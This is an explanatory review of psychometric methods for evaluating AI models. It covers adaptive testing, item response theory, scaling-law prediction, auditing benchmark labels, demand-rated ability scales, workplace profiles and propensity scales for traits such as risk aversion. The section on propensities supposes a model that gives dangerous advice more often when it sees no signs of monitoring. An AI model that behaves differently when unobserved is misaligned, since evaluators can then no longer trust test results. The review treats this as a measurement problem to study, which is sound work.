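In an adaptive test, a computer re-estimates the AI model's ability after each answer, picks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate, and stops when the standard error is small enough. Under a Rasch model, reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 questions if the AI model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one, and about 240 if it has an 88 per cent chance.

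Maia Polo and colleagues tried an adaptive version of their test, which predicted MMLU scores better than the fixed version but took over five minutes of computation. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that adaptive tests should generally replace fixed benchmarks, partly because of leaked questions. By 2026 researchers had built several adaptive systems, including ATLAS and a test of medical knowledge tried on 38 language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that 1 to 3 per cent of the questions in their eight safety benchmarks are enough to predict a model's results. They also use the calibrated questions to detect when a company has changed a model without announcing it, by checking whether the model's new answers fit its earlier estimated ability.

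These predictions rely on question difficulties estimated from other models' results. When those difficulties don't hold for a new model, as with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the model's estimated ability depends on which questions are selected.

### From simple benchmarks to harder tasks

A shortened benchmark still requires the new model to answer some of the original questions. Predicting a model's score on a benchmark it has never taken is harder. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tries to use results on simpler tests to predict how well models will perform on tasks such as operating as an agent.

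Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. They hold only within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way, and few families have more than five sizes. Ruan and colleagues wanted one relation for all families. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and calculated the principal components. The first three held about 97 per cent of the variance and the first alone nearly 80. (Three components of eight tests must hold at least 37.5 per cent, even if the tests have nothing in common.) Within each family, the first component, S1, rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, C:

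S1 = u + k × log C

The numbers u and k differ between families, because some developers get more out of the same computation. The second relation is the same for every family. It gives a model's error rate E on a harder task:

log-odds of E = α + β1 S1 + β2 S2 + β3 S3

Ruan and colleagues estimated α and the β's from weaker models and then applied the equation to stronger ones. They report that an equation fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. They also predicted abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models and the gains from prompting a model to reason step by step.

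They call the components "capability measures", but point out that these are sums of observed results, not latent variables that have to be estimated. In that respect the method is purely descriptive. The assumption that the second equation holds for every family goes beyond description, since it implies that two models with the same three values will do equally well on the harder task, however their developers trained them. A developer could falsify this by finding a kind of training that raises scores on the eight benchmarks without improving agents' performance.

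Kearns's later comparison of factors with principal components was too uncertain to settle which summary to use. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of 133 target benchmarks, estimates how reliable each prediction is from features of the benchmark and the model, and from how much different predictors disagree. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) covers the case where the model has answered nothing on the target benchmark, few other models have taken it, and those few mostly answered different questions.

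When results are this patchy, a plain average can mislead, because a model that has taken only easy tests looks strong. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that item response theory works much better. Outside language tasks, however, the paper's evidence comes from results simulated with a two-parameter item response model, which guarantees that the theory's assumptions hold. The simulations are a fair test of averaging when the theory is true, but they don't show whether real results outside language tasks fit the theory.

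### Finding bad questions

Latent-variable models can also reveal faults in a benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong official answers among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using the responses of 114 models. They give each question a floor c and a ceiling d as well as a discrimination and a difficulty:

P = c + (d − c) × e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

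The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the official answer. For a sound question, it should be close to 1. If the official answer is wrong, stronger models will tend to give it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, and flagged the question if a ceiling of 0 fitted better. One flagged question was about business etiquette in Japan, and the official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

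Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions as suspicious. Of these, 81 per cent had a wrong official answer or no single best one, compared with 3 per cent of the questions they didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95 per cent had a wrong answer. These labels came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. The check is weak because a misconception shared by strong models could lead them both to flag a question and to confirm the flag. Land and Bikel also read flagged questions themselves and traced many errors to automatic labelling rules or to older benchmarks that later ones had copied.

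Ranking questions by how often the ten best models disagreed with the official answer gave 91.5 per cent precision in the top 200, not far below 95 per cent, so most of the benefit came from this simple count. With either method, the auditor doesn't need to know what ability the 114 models share, because a flag only marks a question to read and a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

The same audit found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the suspected wrong labels 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Its training data might have included the benchmark questions by accident, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel say that one cannot tell from the responses which explanation is true, although a company deciding whether to use the model might well want to know.

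### The defence of psychometrics

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose measuring a small number of constructs, latent variables such as clinical reasoning that are supposed to underlie performance on many tasks, because nobody can test a general assistant on every task its users might think of. They say that if a system excelled in communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, we could "confidently predict" how it would do as a medical assistant, even in forms of medicine that don't exist yet. They also expect constructs to explain a system's successes and failures, and they value psychometrics for its methods of checking whether a test is consistent and measures what it should.

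Their evidence for prediction is mainly about people. Cognitive ability predicts school grades, for instance, and personality predicts health and job satisfaction. For AI, they cite the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found, but those factors summarize results on 27 tasks, and the study did not test whether they predict results on new ones.

Wang and colleagues themselves warn against carrying findings over from people to machines. People answer a personality questionnaire in much the same way when the questions are in reverse order, but a language model may give very different answers. They also point out that fast thinking often goes with high ability in people, whereas smaller AI models tend to be faster without being cleverer. These are good reasons not to interpret an AI system's result on a human test as if it were a person's, and to doubt that a construct will predict an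 AI system's performance just because a similar construct does so for people.

Wang and colleagues' programme would supply some of the missing evidence. It requires test designers to specify the content and difficulty of items in advance, and to check scores against outcomes outside the test, such as user satisfaction. This is much more than fitting a model to a table of passes and failures, and closer to what Voudouris and colleagues ask for. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both papers. However, Wang and colleagues are more willing to use factor analysis to identify constructs, and they leave open whether a fine-tuned model is the same "person" as the original. This matters in practice because someone who treats the two as the same will reuse the original's score.

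*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, defines ability narrowly, as a latent measure of performance within a stated benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and warns against treating it as general intelligence or reasoning competence. It also fits a separate scale for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and doesn't compare scores across subjects.

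Ability estimates depended on the testing protocol. Twenty-two models appeared on both the Open LLM Leaderboard, which recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and HELM, which recorded only whether its answer was right. The HELM results tended to give the same models higher abilities, partly because of how the scores are calculated. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question, its average probability is 60 per cent, but it gets every question right when it picks the most probable option. When the researchers converted the probabilities into answers this way, most of the overall gap closed, though differences remained for particular models and subjects.

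Even with one protocol, ability in this sense isn't the same as accuracy. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different abilities if they fail different questions. Suppose a test has five questions with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. One model passes only the first five and another passes only the other five, so both score 50 per cent. But the two-parameter model weights answers by discrimination, so the first gets 80 per cent of the available weight and the second gets 20 per cent. Those weights reflect how well each question separated the earlier models.

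The modest definition avoids most of the critique because it does not treat the score as a measure of a broad capability. The score can still describe a narrow disposition. For example, the statement that this model would answer about 70 per cent of MMLU correctly, with this prompt and these settings, describes what the model would do in fully specified circumstances. A good short test can support that statement without a theory of what makes the questions hard. Users go beyond the definition when they apply the score to other prompts, other questions or a retrained model.

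### Stronger models and small samples

Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on models newer than those in the fit, and its predictions remained accurate. But on MMLU, the newer models were all released within three weeks, between 30 December and 18 January. They also tested 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance, and the errors grew only slightly. This is decent evidence that the method can predict results for contemporary models, including moderately unusual ones. They warned that errors could be larger if capabilities rose rapidly or if a model failed easy questions while passing hard ones.

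Zhang and colleagues found that this happens with stronger models. When they predicted the results of models better than any in the fit, accuracy fell markedly, and few methods beat the plain average of a random sample of questions. A method of their own did so consistently, but generally by a modest margin. They conclude that benchmark prediction fails where people need it most, with new models of unknown capability. The plain average holds up because it relies only on the random choice of questions. The other methods also assume that a new model will pass and fail questions in the same patterns as earlier models. *Scales++* (2025), which proposes choosing questions by their rated demands instead, calls this a "fragile assumption".

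The number of models is another limit. Simulations in *Joint Estimation* show that errors in item values shrink with the square root of the number of different models, so it takes 400 models to halve the error found with 100. Running the same models again makes their results more precise but doesn't add test-takers. Benchmarks typically have far fewer test-takers and far more items than human tests, which helps explain the unreliable rankings and item values that Jiang and colleagues found in their simulations.

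This problem still partly affects *metabench*, even though it draws on thousands of models, because many of them are modified copies of one another. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to giving a test to "several batches of clones". There are also far fewer frontier models than small downloadable ones, so short tests are best calibrated for the small models, which worry regulators least.

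### Changes in training, prompting and task

Kipnis and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows what can happen when a developer changes a model. They made two versions of their short benchmark that shared no questions, trained three Llama models on version A, and retested them on both versions. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with the answer options in their original order.

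| Model | Gain on version A | Gain on version B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The experiment shows, as intended, that a second version protects against memorized answers. But someone with only version A would have overestimated each model's improvement by about 5 points, four times the typical error of 1.24 points for models not trained on the test. The correlations that made version A a good stand-in for the full benchmarks no longer held once models were trained directly on its questions.

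Ordinary training can also make these predictions less reliable. Maia Polo and colleagues suggested using short tests to follow a model's progress through successive checkpoints. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) tried this and found that, with estimates based on item response theory, the progress curves were noisier and rose less steadily, which made them harder to interpret. Presumably a half-trained model passes and fails different questions from the finished models used to estimate the item values.

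The evidence on prompting is more encouraging. Maia Polo and colleagues used the answers of eight LLaMA models to 750 questions, each presented with 15 different prompt templates. They could predict results for templates they had left out, and for models larger than those in the fit. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' gains from step-by-step reasoning to predict the gains of stronger models. In both studies, the data included the kind of prompting change being predicted, so the researchers could learn its effect without a theory to explain it. Neither study shows that a score can predict the effect of an untried kind of prompting.

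For new types of task, predictions of GPT-4's results as an agent were successful, though they cover only one model. By contrast, a summary of standard benchmark scores would have been nearly useless for predicting results on Haznitrama and colleagues' image-based pattern test.

### When a summary is enough

A developer choosing among fifty lightly modified copies of one model can reasonably rely on a short test, and can check it by running the full benchmark on a few of them. The developer should keep the test questions out of the training data and be cautious about differences between copies that are no larger than the typical error. If the choice turns out badly, running the full benchmark on the leading candidates will usually correct it. An auditor looking for wrong answers needs even less, because the auditor can read the questions.

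The same developer needs to know more when deciding what to train next. Suppose a model has a low law score, and models with high law scores also tend to have high coding scores. A good equation for predicting law scores will give coding a positive weight, but training the model further on code may not improve its law score. To find out, the developer has to train a copy on code and test it. This trial may not reveal the mechanism inside the model, but it provides evidence about what affects the results, which the original table could not.

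It is harder for a regulator to predict whether next year's models could carry out a serious cyberattack, because the models will probably be stronger than any in the data, their developers may train them differently, and the attack may not resemble any benchmark. Once such a model exists, the regulator can test it on tasks as close to the real attack as safety allows. To make a forecast before then, the regulator needs some account of what the attack demands and how a model's chance of success changes as those demands increase.

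## Ability scales built on task demands rated in advance

Psychologists have had a method for relating success on a test item to the item's demands since 1973, when Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model. The difficulty in its Rasch formula is a weighted sum of features that the researcher recorded before anyone took the test:

b_i = w_1 q_i1 + w_2 q_i2 + ... + c

Here q_i1 is the amount of feature 1 in item i, such as the number of steps in a sum, and w_1 is how much each unit of that feature adds to the difficulty. The constant c sets the zero of the scale. The researcher still estimates the weights from passes and failures, but needs only one weight per feature instead of one difficulty per item. The model can therefore assign a difficulty to an item that nobody has attempted, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with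 Explanatory and Predictive Power*. For this reason, Voudouris and colleagues exempt the model from their criticism that item response theory cannot extend to tasks too hard or too dangerous to give.

### Arithmetic with known demands

Voudouris and colleagues sketch how an evaluator could measure a language model's capability in arithmetic. They suggest that success might depend on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the problem involves. They give no figures, but with invented weights for steps and digits, the difficulty of a problem might be

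b = 1.0 × steps + 0.5 × digits − 4

The table applies this to three problems and an imaginary system with an ability of 1.2.

| Problem | Steps | Digits | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 1.0 | 55% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 55% |
| C (untested) | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 43% |

Problem A is hard because of its long numbers, and problem B because of its many steps. A Rasch analysis would also give them equal difficulties, but would not show why. Suppose the developer then trains the system on long numbers, so that each digit adds only 0.2 to the difficulty for this system. Its chance of solving A rises to 88 per cent and its chance of solving B to 69 per cent. An evaluator who knew the features could have predicted that A would become easier than B.

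The equation gives a prediction for problem C even though no system has attempted it. The evaluator can also calculate the effect of adding a digit to any problem, which is impossible with a score from a fixed benchmark.

Fischer's model gives every test-taker the same weights and a single ability. It therefore cannot describe one system that copes well with long numbers and another that copes well with many steps. But an AI system can attempt thousands of problems, so an evaluator can fit the equation to the results of one system alone. For the imaginary system before its extra training, this would give

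log-odds of success = 5.2 − 1.0 × steps − 0.5 × digits

This is a response function for one system, and it doesn't depend on how any other system performed. The evaluator can express the system's capability in units of the demand, much as an engineer expresses fragility as a force. The system succeeds half the time at 4.2 steps when the numbers have two digits, but at only 2.2 steps when they have six.

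New problems can show that the equation is wrong. For example, 444 + 555 and 444 + 556 have the same number of steps and digits, but only the second involves carrying, which it does in every column. If the system often fails only the second, the evaluator has left out a demand that matters. Extrapolation is also risky. If each extra step lowers the log-odds by 1 up to eight steps, the ninth may lower them by much more, for instance because the system runs out of space for its working.

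### Scales for questions of every kind

An evaluator can count digits, but there is no equally simple count for a question about contract law. Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe (annotated demand levels) to put very different questions on common scales. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both the ADeLe paper and the critique of data-driven scores, which cites ADeLe as an example of rating tasks before testing.

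ADeLe has 18 scales of demand. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five concern branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would take. Volume matters because a longer question can be harder even if no part of it is more demanding. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each of ten easy sums right will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

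For each demand, a rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below. In the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

Zhou and colleagues gave the rubrics to the language model GPT-4o, which rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale and then discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and random ratings would score about 0.

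Zhou and colleagues then run a language model on the questions and plot its success rate against one demand at a time. For natural science, they take all questions with a science demand of 3 and no other demand above 3, and calculate the share the model got right. They do the same at the other levels and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had a natural science ability of 4.3.

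Llama got 62 per cent of these science questions right. If someone added many copies of the hardest ones, its percentage would fall below 40, but its ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same. Other models' results don't affect the ability either. A 2026 essay by the ADeLe Team also defends this approach on the grounds that factor analysis can find only capabilities in which the models differ. If all of them read English perfectly, reading English will not appear as a factor.

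However, a model's ability score still depends on what else the questions demand. Suppose a model passes 70 per cent of level-4 science questions that need little mathematics and 30 per cent of those that also need level-4 mathematics. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model passes half of them, so its science ability is about 4. If three quarters of the questions need the mathematics, it passes only 40 per cent and its science ability appears lower. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because of how they select questions, their results depend on correlations between demands in the test.

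The highest ability scores are also partly extrapolated. OpenAI o1, the strongest of the 15 models tested, got 84 per cent of all the questions right, and very few questions were above level 5, where it might have failed. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success would fall to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give that assumption half the total weight. A score above 5 therefore depends heavily on a point that nobody observed. This problem has become more serious as models have improved.

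### Predicting success on unseen questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which ones a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each of the 15 models, using the 18 demand ratings and unguessability. They compared these with two predictors that use the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent word meanings as numbers, and the other was a smaller LLaMA model trained for the task.

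The table shows how well each predictor told successes from failures. A value of 0.84 means that, given one question the model passed and one it failed, the predictor gives the passed question the higher chance of success 84 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 0.50. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained LLaMA |
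|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings did no better than the trained LLaMA, though it took 4 seconds to train on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the LLaMA. Its advantage was largest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the predictor based on embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. On those benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from demand ratings differed from the observed success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained LLaMA.

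The results were weaker for the strongest models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the value for OpenAI o1 was 0.71 with the demand ratings, barely higher than the 0.70 with the trained LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop for such models mainly to having too few very hard questions and to some combinations of demands not being covered.

*Nature* published the paper in 2026. In an essay that year, the ADeLe Team gives figures for unfamiliar tasks that are within 0.006 of the preprint's for every model, so the main finding seems unchanged. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also uses ADeLe's rubrics.

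This is good evidence that the ratings describe something relevant to success, but it does not directly test the ability scores read from the curves, because the predictor does not use them. The predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn almost any pattern linking the ratings to a model's results. Zhou and colleagues say one can also predict results by comparing abilities with demands, but they recommend a separately trained predictor. They also expect atypicality, volume and unguessability to account for an important part of the predictive power, so only part of the predictor's success can count in favour of the scales for reasoning and knowledge.

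### How several demands combine

A question about a legal dispute may demand reading, logic and knowledge of the law. ADeLe's curves each cover one demand, so they don't show how a model's strengths and weaknesses combine on such a question. Burden, Voudouris, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with measurement layouts, statistical models that link a system's capabilities to the rated demands of each item. Their profiles were narrower than ADeLe's, covering abilities such as navigation and vision, and relied on experts to annotate the items.

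In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied measurement layouts to 19,535 questions with demands rated by language models. For each demand k, they define a margin, which is the system's capability minus the level the question demands:

m_k = c_k − D_k

Demands rated 0 drop out. The other margins combine into the log-odds of success, z:

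z = α − (1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ m_k))

The intercept α raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. The number τ determines how far a strength in one capability can make up for a weakness in another. When τ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins, so a large surplus can offset a shortage. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin matters.

Suppose a system has a language capability of 4 and a planning capability of 2, and a question demands level 1 in language and level 2 in planning. The margins are 3 and 0. When α is 0, the chance of success depends on the rule as follows.

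| Rule | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the margins (τ near 0) | 1.5 | 82% |
| Intermediate rule (τ = 1) | 0.64 | 66% |
| Smallest margin only (τ very large) | 0 | 50% |

Prunty and colleagues infer a system's capabilities from which questions it passed. They start with a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing any results, and update it using those results. This produces a range of plausible values for each capability, which stays wide when the questions provide little information about that capability.

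They tested this procedure by simulating results for 20 artificial systems with known capabilities and checking whether it could recover those capabilities. With τ at 1, the correlation between true and estimated values ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across eight capabilities. But they used the same combination rule to simulate the results and to analyse them, and they chose τ = 1 because it made the capabilities easier to recover, not because real systems follow it. They say the test does not establish that the assumptions are empirically valid, and they leave that question to future work.

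Some real systems' profiles also lie outside the range that the simulation tested. The simulation drew its artificial systems from the prior, which puts about 95 per cent of capabilities between 1.4 and 4.6. For six real systems from Google and OpenAI, the average estimate was 5.59 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts), 1.22 for instrumental reasoning and 0.29 for keeping track of hidden objects. The simulation therefore provides little evidence that the procedure works for such uneven profiles.

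The overall level of the scores is also a problem, because raising every capability by 1 and lowering α by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. When Prunty and colleagues gave each artificial system its own α, the procedure recovered the shape of a profile well but almost completely failed to recover its overall level. They therefore used one α for all the systems, which makes their levels comparable. The results still cannot determine the average level of the whole group, which therefore depends on the prior. The prior is centred on 3.0, and the average over the six real systems and eight capabilities is 3.02. Adding a much stronger system would therefore tend to lower the other six systems' scores. This is the harmless kind of population dependence, and fixing α at an agreed value would remove it.

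### From profiles to workplaces

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help employers decide which work to give AI. They asked 410 employees to choose their five most important activities, pick five capabilities essential to each, and divide 100 points among those capabilities. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by these points.

The points measure how important a capability is, not how much of it the work demands. A job might depend mostly on language but require only simple language, so a modest capability would be enough. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe the scores as comparisons between systems, not as probabilities of success. They recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, but they did not test whether systems with higher scores do better at real work.

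Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little from one activity to the next. An employer choosing among these six would have learned almost as much from a single overall score. The profiles might be more useful for deciding which activities to automate, but that requires comparing different capabilities on one scale. Prunty and colleagues say that level 4 in one capability need not equal level 4 in another, which makes their finding that semantic memory is stronger than planning hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues tried to make levels comparable by tying each one to the share of people who could succeed, but a rater assigns the levels from a rubric without testing people.

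### Demands that rise together

Hard questions often make several demands at once, so it can be difficult to tell which one causes a failure. Suppose every problem in the arithmetic test had as many digits as steps. Weights of 1.0 for steps and 0.5 for digits would then fit the results exactly as well as weights of 1.5 and 0, or 0.5 and 1.0. But for problem A, which has two steps and six digits, the three pairs of weights predict success rates of 55, 90 and 14 per cent respectively.

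Real ratings are less extreme, but the problem is still serious. In ADeLe, the demand for forming new concepts correlates above 0.8 with two other demands. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 capabilities, dropped two because their raters disagreed too much about them, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because the demands were so closely correlated. They point out that two demands can occur together without being the same. Merging them makes the estimates more stable, but the profile then can't show which of the merged capabilities a system lacks.

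Zhou and colleagues reply that even a correlation of 0.8 allows some questions to be high on one demand and low on the other, and that the correlations partly reflect their choice of benchmarks. They suggest adding questions that make only a few demands. This would help because a demand's separate effect can be detected only in questions where its level differs from the levels of the other demands. Test-makers could also write such questions deliberately. In arithmetic, for example, they can easily make the numbers longer without adding steps.

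Writing questions this way also guards against differences that nobody has rated, such as confusing instructions in one benchmark. The atypicality scale is meant to measure how familiar a question is, but GPT-4o can only estimate this because it has no access to other models' training data. Zhou and colleagues say their method allows "causal" explanation, such as attributing a failure to one ability that falls short of what the question demands. Researchers can use the ratings to propose such an explanation, but testing it requires changing only the demand on that ability.

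They considered calibrating some scales with generated problems, for instance by adding components to a chain of reasoning, but decided against it because the resulting scales would be too specific and could not be compared with one another. That is a reasonable argument against building the scales this way, but generated problems could still be used to test existing scales.

### Human standards and machine raters

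Tasks that are difficult for people may be easy for a language model, and vice versa, yet ADeLe's levels explicitly refer to how many people could succeed. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised skills, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. They concede that their framework can't resolve this mismatch by itself, and that someone has to compare the ratings with how deployed systems perform.

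Human-centred scales can still be useful if they track what is hard for AI systems, and test results can show whether they do. If a model's success rate hardly falls as a rated demand rises, that demand explains little of what the model finds difficult, at least in those questions. In ADeLe, the curves for attention and for recognising the limits of one's knowledge are steep, while those for social science knowledge are fairly flat. The ratings also help predict performance on whole benchmarks left out of training, which is further evidence that, as a set, they are relevant to machines.

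Good prediction is weaker evidence for these particular 18 scales. The ADeLe Team says that "the initial choice is not that relevant" when researchers then build predictive models and select the dimensions that matter. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted about as well as all 19. If different sets of scales predict equally well, good prediction can't show which set describes the features that make questions hard.

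Using language models as raters could be circular, because they may share the weaknesses of the systems being tested. Prunty and colleagues answer that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts. The rater also never sees which systems passed a question, so the method avoids the direct circularity of estimating difficulty from failures. Still, a rater may overlook a difficulty it cannot recognise, or give a high rating to whatever it finds hard.

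GPT-4o rated the task demands in ADeLe and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its results were the easiest to predict from the ratings. This is probably not because the ratings reflect its own failures, since its results were also the easiest to predict from word embeddings and with the trained LLaMA, neither of which used the ratings.

Comparing different raters is a better check. Prunty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate every question. Rank correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 for the 16 capabilities they kept, and were at most 0.09 for the two they dropped. GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini for semantic memory. Averaging the ratings reduces such biases but cannot remove any that both models share. For scales with correlations near 0.4, it would be worth having people rate a sample too, as Zhou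 and colleagues did.

### How far the methods meet the critics' standard

All these methods still estimate abilities from passes and failures, as the critics' formula allows. An ability in ADeLe is close to an observable quantity, because anyone can give the model more questions at level 4 and see how many it passes. A capability in the workplace profiles is less directly observable, because its value depends on the rule for combining demands.

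The table compares the methods with the three steps that Voudouris and colleagues require.

| Method | States which demands matter | Measures them without using results | Varies each demand to find its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logistic test model, for arithmetic | Yes | Yes, by counting | Yes, if someone writes the problems for this purpose |
| ADeLe | Yes, 18 general demands | Yes, mostly with one language model as rater | Partly, because demands vary together in existing questions |
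| Workplace profiles | Yes, but in merged groups | Yes, with two language models as raters | Partly, for the same reason |

ADeLe and the workplace profiles could meet the last requirement without new statistical methods. An evaluator could take a few hundred questions with known ratings and write a second version of each that raises one demand by a level and leaves the others unchanged. If a model's success rate on the new versions falls by about as much as its curve predicts, the curve describes the effect of that demand and not just the effect of other features that tend to occur with it in existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues say they have not yet used their rubrics to design or generate questions.

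## Scales for propensities such as risk aversion and honesty

Scales built on rated demands rely on the assumption that more of a capability never makes success less likely, but the same is often not true of propensities. An investor who likes risk too much takes bad gambles, and one who fears it too much turns down good ones. Voudouris and colleagues say that too much honesty can also be unsafe, and they expect the response functions of many propensities to differ in shape from those of capabilities.

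The circumstances are also harder to specify for a propensity. They are mostly incentives, such as whether the user presents a harmful request as justified, whether a refusal would seem to disappoint the user, and whether there are signs of monitoring. A test can itself be a sign of monitoring. If a model gives dangerous advice 1 per cent of the time when someone seems to be watching and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, an evaluator whose prompts all look like tests will find only the lower rate.

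### Two ways to fail an item

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* accounts for the fact that too much of a propensity can cause failure by giving each item an interval of propensity levels that lead to success. One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second option is best. A system that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and one that is too risk-seeking takes the chance of $500. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion and negative numbers mean risk-seeking, the interval for this item runs from −3 to 1.

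The formula multiplies two logistic curves, one for each limit:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits, and σ is the logistic function. One curve rises as θ passes the lower limit and the other falls as θ passes the upper limit. The product alone would always peak below 1, and lowest for narrow intervals. The paper therefore makes the curves steeper when the interval is narrow, and chooses A so that success is certain at the midpoint. If r is half the width of the interval and a₀ is the basic steepness, then

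a = a₀ + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a × r)²

For the three offers r is 2. With a₀ = 1, this gives a steepness of 1.65 and an A of 1.08.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Chance of making the best choice |
|---|---|
| −4 | 17% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

If an item has no upper limit, the falling curve equals 1 everywhere and the formula becomes the two-parameter model for capabilities. An item needs two limits because its midpoint alone would be ambiguous. Attitude to risk does not affect whether a system knows that 7 is odd, so the interval for that item is infinitely wide. The interval is very narrow for a choice between a sure $100, an even chance of $202 and a 1 per cent chance of $10,000. These are worth $100, $101 and $100 on average, so only a nearly risk-neutral system makes the best choice, which is the even chance. Both intervals have their midpoint at or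 near zero.

GPT-4.1 sets the limits using a written rubric. It starts at level 0 and moves outwards one level at a time, assessing whether a system at that level would probably still choose the unbiased option. It doesn't use the tested systems' results, so the method meets the critics' demand for an independent measurement of the circumstances. For gambles, the limits depend on an incentive, the amount of money a biased choice gives up. The estimate of θ is then the value that makes a system's passes and failures most probable.

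### Models with instructions to be biased

The paper tests four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. It uses 1,412 multiple-choice questions meant to be easy, so that wrong answers reflect bias rather than inability. In one question, the system must choose between a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. Yellow is the most efficient, so only a strong colour preference should stop a system from choosing it.

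Twelve language models answered the questions under seven standing instructions, ranging from −3 to +3 on each scale, and also with no instruction. The +2 instruction for risk aversion tells the model to prefer certainty unless the risky option has a massive advantage, such as an expected value more than twice that of the safe one. The estimated propensities mostly matched the instructed levels, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but for extraversion only 4 of the 12 models reached 0.9.

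So the method can usually detect a deliberately introduced bias. However, the instructions nearly restate the rubric, so a high correlation may mainly show that the models can apply a written rule and that GPT-4.1 interprets the levels in the same way. It is weak evidence about the propensities a model has without such instructions.

Some of the estimates without instructions are hard to believe. Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is close to the most reckless level. When told to have an absolute preference for the largest possible gain, it scored only −0.27, and when told to have no preference, it scored 1.33. The model is unlikely to be far more reckless by default than when told to be reckless. It may have been choosing wrong answers for some other reason, such as misjudging expected values. The paper also describes OpenAI's o1 as leaning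 towards introversion, with a score of −0.94, but the standard error is 1.96, so o1 could be anywhere from strongly introverted to quite extraverted.

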